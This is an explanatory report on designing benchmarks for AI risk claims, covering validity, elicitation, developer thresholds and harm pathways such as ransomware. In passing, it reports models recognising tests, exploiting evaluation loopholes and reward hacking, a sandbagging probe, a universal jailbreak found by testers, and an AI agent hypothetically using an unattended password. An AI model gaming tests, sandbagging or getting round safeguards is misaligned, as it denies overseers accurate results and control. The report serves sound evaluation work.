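# How to design a benchmark for a claim about AI risk

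## What is a benchmark for an AI risk claim made of?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring what a system does on them. Researchers have mostly used benchmarks to compare systems, such as to find which model translates better or writes more code that runs. The results of a benchmark for a risk claim should instead support or refute a statement about danger, for instance that someone with no security training can use a certain system to break into an ordinary office network for a few hundred dollars.

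Companies already act on results of this kind. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, records that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding leaves open whether a novice with one of those models would make any real progress, and how much weight it deserves depends on how the testers built their tests.

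### From harm to decision

A benchmark for an AI risk claim has seven parts: a harm, a claim, tasks, outputs, a grader, a metric and a decision. The harm might be a criminal gang locking a hospital's computers and demanding a ransom. Nobody can test for that directly, so the designer writes a claim, a statement that a test could show to be false. A capability claim states what a particular AI system can do, or what a person can do with its help, under which conditions, at what cost and how reliably. The designer then picks tasks that bear on the claim, such as breaking into a copy of a small company's network with a known weakness.

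The system attempts the task and produces an output, such as a written answer, a program, or a network in a changed state. A grader decides whether the output meets the success criterion, which defines what counts as completing the task. The grader can be a program, another language model or a human expert. A metric combines the verdicts from many tasks into a number, such as the share of tasks the system solved on its first attempt. Someone then uses the number to decide whether to release the system, hold it back, add safeguards or test further.

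A driving test has the same seven parts. The harm is that unskilled drivers kill people. The claim is that this candidate can drive alone on public roads without endangering anyone. The task is a forty-minute drive with a few set manoeuvres. The output is what the car does during the drive, and the grader is the examiner in the passenger seat. The metric is a count of faults against a pass mark, and the decision is whether to issue a licence.

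Each link in the driving test can fail separately. If new drivers mostly crash at night with friends in the car, a claim about calm daylight driving misses the harm, however well the examiner tests it. The claim may be fine, but the task may be parking in an empty yard. The route may be fine too, but an instructor with dual controls may quietly brake for the candidate, so the driving isn't all the candidate's own. The examiner may pass anyone who chats pleasantly. The scoring may let eight trivial faults outweigh running a red light. Even if all of that is in order, the licensing office may issue a lorry licence after a test in a hatchback. The candidate gets the same result sheet in every case, and it doesn't show which link failed.

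A strong link does not make up for a weak one. A benchmark with ten thousand tasks and a flawless grader provides no evidence about attacks on hospitals if its tasks are unrelated to how people carry them out.

Each part depends on those before it, except that the decision, which comes last, has to be known at the start. In its *Best Practice* of July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to settle first why they are evaluating, because the purpose shapes everything after it, including how they score and report. (The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the European Union.) For example, mean accuracy suits a question about typical performance, while the Network suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment. An average over attempts is of little use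 to a company that wants to know whether a model could ever complete an attack.

A benchmark also has a construct, which is the ability or behaviour that the designer wants to measure. The construct sits between the claim and the task, and nobody can observe it, unlike the score. The International Network asks evaluators to define the construct precisely and in advance, to state what they leave out, and to separate any component skills that might blur the result. If a hacking task has instructions so obscure that half the systems misread them, the score reflects both hacking and reading ability, and it may be impossible to separate the two afterwards.

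### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Tests of AI systems can measure three separate things. A capability test measures what a system can do. A propensity test measures how likely it is to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise. A safeguard test measures how well the protections around the system hold, usually by having people or programs attack them. These protections include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using filters to block such requests.

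The three are easy to confuse because one output can bear on all of them. Suppose a model declines to answer a question about a toxic compound. It may be unable to answer, or it may be able to but refuse, and a grader that only checks for correct answers records a zero either way. Reading that zero as a lack of ability would be a mistake if a user could get the answer by rewording the question. This is why the International Network wants evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off during the test, and to justify the choice.

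A recent chemistry benchmark, DualChem, keeps two of these measurements separate. Scale AI developed it with a centre at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 expert-curated questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. To measure capability, Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. The models answered roughly half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Scale separately checked whether models answered questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous, and they mostly did. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such relationship.

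Both numbers need some care. Whether 67% is a lot depends on what a chemist would score on the same questions, or a novice with a search engine. Scale's research lead described the aim partly as finding out how much uplift a novice can get, uplift being how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they already have. Accuracy on questions shows what the model knows, and how much of that a novice can put to use is a different quantity, which takes human participants to measure. As for the refusals, a rate on plainly worded questions shows how the safeguards do when nobody is attacking them, which is the easy case. (One could equally call it a measure of propensity. The border between the two is not very clean.)

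From here on, this report deals mainly with capability tests, partly because if a system cannot do a dangerous thing even when skilled people work hard to draw out its best performance, its tendencies and safeguards matter much less for that particular harm. But a model's propensities can affect its score on a capability test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves differently under test, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

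### Validity and reproducibility

Evaluators have borrowed terms from older sciences, mainly psychology, to describe how a test can succeed or fail. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure rather than something else. The parking test in the empty yard lacks construct validity for a claim about driving because it measures only parking. A multiple-choice biology exam has the same problem if the claim is about someone's ability to rescue a failing experiment, because the exam may reward recall, while rescuing an experiment also takes judgement.

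A test has internal validity if its score came about in the way the designer thinks it did. A driving test loses it if the instructor helps with the dual controls. The International Network lists equivalent problems for language models, including searching for the benchmark's answers online, disabling the checks that a program fails, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Other faults lower the score. For example, a provider may serve a degraded version of the model, which can be hard to detect from an overall average.

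A less obvious threat is that evaluators can fit their method to the benchmark's items. To elicit a model's best performance, they try many prompts and settings, and the problem arises if they choose among these using the same items on which they later report results. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap: a handful (say, two to five) to inspect by hand, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30%, which nobody should look at during tuning, for the final result. The percentages are a rule of thumb. A very large benchmark can use a much smaller share for tuning, since the number of tuning items matters more than their percentage.

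External validity is the degree to which a result under test conditions holds in the real world. A model's ability to recognise tests can weaken it, because the cues that reveal a test are unlikely to be present in ordinary use. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the International Network cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

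Generalizing from a benchmark's questions to other questions of the same kind is a smaller step than generalizing to the real world, and it comes first. NIST published a statistical framework for this step, AI 800-3, in February 2026. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that the framework separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions. The two can differ, and they need different calculations. Similarly, a learner driver who passes on Tuesday's route may not be likely to pass on every route the examiner might have picked. Even a driver who is likely to pass on any of them may not be ready for the motorway at night, and high generalized accuracy likewise doesn't establish how a model will perform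 in the real world.

Reproducibility means that another team, following the same procedure, gets the same result. This is difficult with language models. Their outputs vary somewhat even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove the random choice between possible next words, because of how providers process requests in batches. Two providers can also serve nominally the same model with materially different abilities. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to keep complete logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all the settings. A reproducible result can still be wrong, for example if the examiner consistently favours pleasant chat.

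These properties conflict with one another. A realistic task, with a live network and people responding to events, is difficult to run the same way twice. Programs and language models grade cheaply and consistently, but the International Network warns that the wish to automate pushes designers to test abilities that a machine can easily score rather than the ones they set out to measure. This second problem seems harder to notice, because the resulting benchmark looks tidier than the one it replaced.

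Some of these terms have regulatory weight in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accompanies its AI Act. The International Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote these three qualities, partly for companies with duties under the Act.

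Construct validity is not on the list by name. A designer would do better to argue for it separately, even if no regulator asks, because external validity may not cover it. A score that reflects the wrong ability should be a poor guide to the real world, but it can be a good one for a while by accident. For example, if newer models improve at everything at once, scores on a general science quiz will track hacking skill quite well until somebody trains a model for one and not the other.

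### What official guidance covers

Most official guidance is for people who run benchmarks that others built. The fullest American text is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft that NIST announced on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. NIST concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and expects to write further voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. Public comment closed on 31 March. The International Network was still citing the initial draft in July, and searches up to late November 2026 found no final version.

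The International Network's document builds on that draft and states its own limits. It does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations or interpret the results. It also leaves out safeguard tests, propensity tests, studies of human uplift and assessments that need domain experts. For agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own, it mostly refers readers to other sources. Of the seven parts, it gives the most detailed advice on the middle ones, getting outputs from a model and grading them. It says little about how to get from a harm to a task, or from a number to a decision. On construct validity, it asks designers to justify the benchmark's relevance to real-world applications, give a rationale for the tasks and metrics, compare the benchmark with existing ones for similar abilities, and discuss its limitations.

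A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, is closer to what a benchmark designer does. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft in August, with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the framework is a four-stage method for organisations to develop their own assessments. An organisation starts from its objectives and puts the AI system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which yield data on the concepts it wants to measure. NIST intends the method for almost any kind of AI, from statistical models to agents. Because the method is this broad and starts from whatever the organisation wants to know about its system, a designer with a risk claim still has to work out how a task connects to a harm.

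NIST has since devoted a draft to uplift. On 24 November 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft, SP 2400-801, for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses to mean AI in general, following a September 2026 executive order on the wording of federal agencies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The new term does not indicate how capable the tested systems are.

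## How is a worry about AI turned into a claim that a test can check?

The claim "AI helps hackers" is too vague to test and hard to dispute, because it covers everything from explaining what a firewall does to carrying out a bank theft without human help. Broad official statements of risk are often no more precise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk of large-scale cyberattacks that a model makes possible, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This identifies a topic, but a tester could not work out from it which model to run, which tasks to use, or what result would count against the worry.

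To turn a worry about AI into a capability claim, the designer has to specify eight things: the system and its safeguards, the user, the class of tasks, the tools, the budget, the reliability, the baseline for comparison and the threshold.

### Filling in the slots

"AI" doesn't specify which system to test, so suppose the worry is about a particular model, M. The public uses M through a product that refuses some requests and filters others. Someone who stole a copy of M could avoid the filters and perhaps train away the refusals. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises evaluators to test both the whole system and the underlying model, because the two behave differently. To test a claim about capability, the designer would usually choose M with its safeguards off.

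"Hackers" covers people with ten years of experience and people with none. If the worry is about newcomers, the user might be someone who has worked in IT support but never in security. "Helps" has to be replaced with an observable event, such as taking administrator control of a small office network whose software has known, unpatched flaws. The claim is now that an IT support worker using M with its safeguards off can take control of a small office network with known flaws.

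A test could show that to be false, but two honest teams could still get opposite answers if one gave its participants an afternoon and a chat window, and the other gave them a month, a program that lets M run commands by itself, and $20,000 of model use. So the claim also needs to specify the tools (such as free security software and an ordinary agent program) and the budget (such as two working days and $300). It also needs to specify a success rate, since succeeding once in fifty attempts and every time are different abilities.

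The comparator is what the designer measures M against. Without one, the designer would credit M with things the participants could already do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators consider measuring what a system adds beyond web search, though it accepts that absolute measurements suit some questions better, such as whether a system shows harmful bias at all. The threshold is the result at which somebody has agreed to act.

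With every slot filled, the worry has become this: people who have worked in IT support but never in security, using M with its safeguards off, free security software and an ordinary agent program, can take control of small office networks with known flaws in at least half of their attempts, within two days and for $300, and they succeed at least three times as often as similar people who have a search engine and the same software but no M. It is an ugly sentence, but it tells a tester what to build. Changing any one slot changes the test:

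| Slot | In the claim above | Changed to | What the test then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and safeguards | M, safeguards off | The public product | People who try to get past the filters |
| User | IT support worker | Nobody: M acts alone | No participants, but a network that M can attack unattended |
| Class of tasks | Known flaws, small offices | Undiscovered flaws in well-defended software | Current real software, and experts to confirm each find |
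| Tools | Free software, ordinary agent program | Whatever a skilled team would build | Engineers who build a setup for these tasks |
| Budget | Two days, $300 | Two months, $50,000 | Long runs, with results at several levels of spending |
| Reliability | Half of attempts | One attempt in a hundred | About 300 attempts, for a 95% chance of seeing one success |
| Comparator | Similar people without M | Last year's model | Both models under the same conditions |
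| Threshold | Three times as often | A tenth more often | Far more participants |

The last row can decide whether a study is affordable. If half of the participants with M succeed and only a sixth of those without it, about 30 people in each group will usually be enough to show the difference. If the rates are 50% and 45%, it takes about 1,600 in each group. (Both figures assume a conventional test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

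The system slot caused an apparent contradiction in November 2026, although it looks like the easiest to fill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two of the company's documents, dated a day apart. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called the judgement uncertain. In an amended prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". As Zinner points out, both can be true, since the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading. A benchmark can provide direct evidence only about the card's claim, because nobody can run tasks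 on a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Defining the class of tasks

Many benchmarks aim to measure something less tangible than taking control of an office network, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and their designers have to define the word before they can pick tasks for it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often researchers do so. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They checked a language model's screening against human labels on 50 papers, then used the model to cut the set to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the experts filled in the same questionnaire on what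 the benchmark was for, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its creators concluded.

About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the field has several rival definitions or no clear one. Roughly 41% of all the papers therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

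The researchers often chose tasks for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers they took all their tasks from data that was easy to get, and in another 27% they took some of them from such data. Bean and colleagues give the example of borrowing questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score won't predict how well it calculates with large ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

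The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because two experts who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also consists of conference papers, and companies' private tests for dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

Designers can't always be blamed for using a contested definition, since they can't wait for the field to agree on what reasoning is. Like the International Network, Bean and colleagues want designers to state a definition, say what it leaves out (repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning, for instance) and measure the parts of a composite ability separately. About 61% of the papers they reviewed treated their target as a composite. Taking over a network is also a composite ability, because the attacker has to find a flaw, use it and then move between machines. A single score doesn't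 show which of these steps the model cannot do.

### The thresholds that companies use

Developers have published claims of this kind in their safety policies as thresholds that trigger stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A system that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

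In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The definition therefore specifies the user, the class of tasks and the comparator, but it omits the budget and the reliability and doesn't quantify "meaningful".

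The fixed 2021 baseline matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold. But a control group cannot easily search the web as it was in 2021, now that search engines put AI-written answers at the top of the page.

The High threshold for cybersecurity leaves out the human user. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A critic objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this is vague, and that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. For example, the claim about IT support workers could be true of M, and M might still fall short of High,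 although "including" gives OpenAI some room to decide that M reaches it.

The wording for AI that improves AI is the most exact, because it includes a comparator, a number and a duration. One of the two ways to reach Critical there is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has been going on for months by the time anyone can confirm it. The other way, the leading indicator, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It could give an earlier warning, but two testers could easily disagree about whether a system qualifies.

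Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 divides the worry about chemical and biological weapons into two threats, CB-1 and CB-2. In CB-1, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to gain access to known kinds of weapons. In CB-2, moderately resourced actors, including teams with expert backing, develop and deploy novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A test for CB-1 would therefore study novices and known methods, while a test for CB-2 needs experts and problems without a published answer.

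Anthropic credited Claude Opus 4.6 with high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. Its conclusion about CB-1 relied on safeguards, such as filters that monitor conversations in real time, while its conclusion about CB-2 relied on the model's limits. In its summary, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not give uplift to "already well-resourced actors" in producing novel weapons, or enough help to novices. The CB-2 threat model, however, is about moderately resourced actors, who fall between those groups. Anthropic presumably meant to cover them, but a model that adds little to a state laboratory could still help a small team with one biologist a good deal.

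The CB-2 threshold has since changed. ConductAtlas, a site that keeps records of company policies, quotes version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, in which the threshold covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 also lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. The new CB-2 wording requires comparing the model with rare specialists. A model that greatly speeds up a team without replacing its specialist might count as a CB-2 danger under the February description but not under this one, so a "no" under one wording does not imply a "no" under the other. OpenAI's thresholds may also change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework.

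### Three kinds of claim and the harness each needs

A model works on a long task through a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), written for outside evaluators, OpenAI bases the choice of harness on the claim being tested. The playbook distinguishes claims about what a system can do at its best, under strong elicitation, claims that compare systems, and claims about how well safeguards hold. It does not cover how to test a model's propensities.

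To test a claim that a system can do a class of tasks, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible setup, with the tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. Leaving out even a small part of that setup can make a test understate what the model can do. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant parts of earlier work as an interaction grows.

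Budget has a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, which does not specify whether that is a relative gain or one in percentage points. Performance was still improving at the largest budget, so the test does not show where it would level off, and an attacker could pay for more tokens than the testers used. The score shows only that the model can do at least this much under these conditions, and OpenAI asks evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound, not a ceiling.

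To test a claim that system A outperforms system B, evaluators need to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. The independent evaluator METR does this when it estimates time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new software, it reran models under the new conditions so that the effects of these changes would not be mistaken for differences in ability.

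A fair comparison can still understate both systems, and it may also favour one of them. For example, OpenAI offers its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for coding agents, but a rival's model may be less suited to it.

To test a claim about safeguards, evaluators specify an adversary and a budget, then mount the strongest credible attack within those limits. The harness is part of that attack. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5 this way, they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the model's protections on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and built a harness that carried the method from one step to the next. Testing with simple prompts would have supported a claim only about attackers who use simple prompts. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is for the specified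 adversary.

### Claims that a capability is present or absent

The claims "M can do this" and "M cannot do this" need different evidence, even when every slot is the same. Let *c* be the best performance that real users could get from a system, *s* the score that testers measured, and *t* the level at which the harm becomes plausible. If the successes are genuine, *s* cannot be higher than *c*, so a score at or above *t* shows that the capability is present. Testers may have missed some of what the system can do, so to show that the capability is absent, they also need a bound *g* on how much they missed, and *s* + *g* must be below *t*.

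One clean success is enough to show that a system can do a task at all. A success isn't clean if, for example, the model saw the answer in training, a human did the hard part, or the model took a shortcut. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking, in which a model gains its score through a loophole instead of doing the work.

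Showing that a capability is absent is harder, first because *g* can be large. OpenAI tries to keep it small by testing with the highest settings, the best available harnesses, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it also recommends fine-tuning the model (training it further), since attackers could do the same. It still treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Yet its framework allows the company's Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a model is below High when its scores on automated tests stay under levels set beforehand. That conclusion is sound only if those levels are far enough below the point of real danger to allow for capability the testers missed.

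A model might also deliberately score below its ability. Apollo, another outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores could lead to it losing abilities or not being deployed, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. This makes its correct answers somewhat less reassuring.

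The other safeguard against a false "no" is to test a task that is easier than causing the harm. If a serious attack requires the ability to do a certain exercise, a model that fails the exercise under strong elicitation cannot carry out the attack. Anthropic has reasoned this way about a set of hacking puzzles, calling consistent success on them "likely a minimum requirement for models to meaningfully assist in cyber operations". The argument depends on the exercise being necessary, and a model that fails the puzzles might still help a criminal by writing convincing emails. Even if the exercise is necessary, passing it does not show that the model could carry out the attack.

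If a model passes the test, the developer can no longer argue that the capability is absent, but may not be able to show that it is present either. OpenAI was in that position in August 2026 with Astra, which it had not yet released. Under one of the two definitions of Critical in cybersecurity, a model can find flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for them, with no human involved. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this capability in Astra. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

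By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had moved to claiming that the capability was present. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Those two are better evidence than the perfect score, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

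This is strong evidence that Astra can do such things. But the threshold refers to "many" systems and "all severity levels", and the published examples cover a few targets, so the conclusion rests partly on generalizing from them or on evidence that OpenAI has not published. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports much larger numbers for a specialised model in November, including working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The threshold requires that no human intervene, but OpenAI says the model "helped develop" those exploits, which leaves it unclear how much of the work people did.

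### Do developers' reports support their conclusions?

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities. His main complaint is that the companies report results, often strong ones, and then assert that the model is safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

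Stein-Perlman's first example is OpenAI's biology tests of o3. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so were still below its High threshold. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point where scores can no longer rise much. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts. Answering questions is easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, so these results don't show whether o3 could have done that. OpenAI may have had a good argument for its conclusion, but Stein-Perlman objects that it didn't publish the argument or say what result would have changed its mind.

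He makes the same objection to DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave results from six multiple-choice tests in this area but no human baseline. He is less critical of DeepMind's cyber tests, where the scores were low enough to suggest that the model lacked the capability.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation, in examples he admits he cherry-picked. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with more effort, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He agrees with Meta that its model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests could not support that conclusion. DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Anthropic scored its Sonnet 3.7 model at 0.24 on part of a research benchmark on which METR had scored the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic had noted that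 its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman wanted to know why.

In a comment on the post, one reader defended the companies' high bars, arguing that models look more capable on current tests than they are in real work because the tests don't require long memory or continued learning. That may well be right, and it would explain why OpenAI was not alarmed by expert-level scores. It would also mean that the company had no test left on which a dangerous model would score differently from a harmless one.

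No developer seems to have replied to the post in public. About a year later, OpenAI asked for much of what the post recommends: a stated claim, the elicitation methods, the budget, and reasons to think the setup is a credible stand-in for the capability. But it addressed these requests to outside evaluators, and it did not ask them to state which result would change the conclusion. Anthropic's risk reports now set out parts of their reasoning as numbered claims, which makes it easier for an outsider to dispute a particular step. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the methodology of the company's risk report while agreeing that the risk is low.

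## Why would success on a task be evidence about a harm?

A test in which IT support workers use model M to take over small office networks covers only the middle of a ransomware attack. An attacker first has to pick a victim and find a way in. Taking over the network then does little damage by itself, because the attacker still has to lock the files the business can't work without, spoil the backups and get the owner to pay. The test result is strong evidence about ransomware if taking over the network is the step that stops people today, and weak evidence if something else does.

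To find out which, the designer writes out the harm pathway, the steps by which an actor or an AI system would get from intention or error to harm.

### Laying out the pathway

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which estimated the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it into smaller failures. The engineers used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts from one mishap and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. A benchmark designer can use both methods by starting from the locked files and asking what must have happened just before, then working forwards from the attacker's first move to check for missing steps.

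The actor comes first, because a step that is trivial for a state agency may be impossible for a teenager. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines each pathway by an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the kind of attack. It sorts actors into five grades, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use, can start from a similar list. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) summarises one template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The template divides that claim by threat actor, harm vector and target.

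Murray and colleagues arrived at nine pathways after dropping combinations that were unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. Excluding the second group saves a lot of work, but it means nobody can use the nine pathways to estimate how often AI makes little difference.

For each step, the designer then lists what the actor needs and which defences are already in place. For ransomware against a small firm, a rough version might look like this:

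| Step | What the attacker needs | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | Time, and a way to find exposed systems | Firms that expose very little |
| Get in | A known flaw or a stolen password | Software updates, two-step login |
| Take administrator control | Skill in an unfamiliar network | Separate accounts, monitoring software |
| Lock the files and backups | Working ransomware | Backups kept offline |
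| Collect the money | A way to receive payment and stay hidden | Police, banks, owners who refuse |

The middle column separates what a language model can supply, such as skill and know-how, from what it mostly can't, such as a way to launder money. The last column is easy to forget when building a test. For example, the third step is easier on a practice network with no monitoring software than it is in most firms, so a score from that network overstates what the model could do in those firms.

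If the actor is an AI agent that has gone wrong, the same columns apply with different entries. The agent might need a password left within its reach and a few hours when nobody checks on it. Limited permissions and a person who reads the logs might stand in its way.

### Which step should the task test?

A task bears directly on the harm if it tests a necessary step, one where failure stops the attack. Murray and colleagues applied this rule to the 14 kinds of move in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They left a move out of a pathway if they could not name a failure there that would stop the whole attack. In the ransomware table, writing the ransomware is not a necessary step, because a criminal who can't program can rent it from someone who can. A model's inability to write ransomware is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

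The designer wants to test the bottleneck, a step that is hard today and would most raise the chance of harm if it became easier. Some necessary steps are already easy. Every attacker has to choose a victim, for example, but hardly anyone gives up at that point, so a model that is very good at choosing victims adds little risk.

There are at least two ways to look for bottlenecks. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Rodriguez and colleagues counted any step that takes at least 10% of a cyberattack's total resources as a bottleneck, then measured how much AI reduced the cost of that step. Murray and colleagues prefer to ask how likely each step is to succeed, partly because they think likelihood carries over better to other kinds of harm.

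Cost and likelihood of success can point to different steps. Guessing a password costs almost nothing but nearly always fails, while renting servers for a month is expensive but nearly always works. Cost is probably the better guide for a gang with a budget, and likelihood for a novice who may never succeed.

The task also has to be hard for the same reasons as the step toward harm that it represents. Many cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small program to find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles require real hacking techniques, but the solver knows there is a flaw to find, and a real attacker doesn't. If most of the difficulty in real attacks lies in working out where to look, the puzzles leave out most of what makes the step hard.

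The designer should also list what the task leaves out and consider whether each omission raises or lowers the score. Leaving out defenders who respond makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while leaving out hired help and bought tools makes it look less dangerous. A benchmark may also leave out whole steps. Each of the three tasks in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) matches a step towards obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence, and the paper acknowledges the steps it does not cover.

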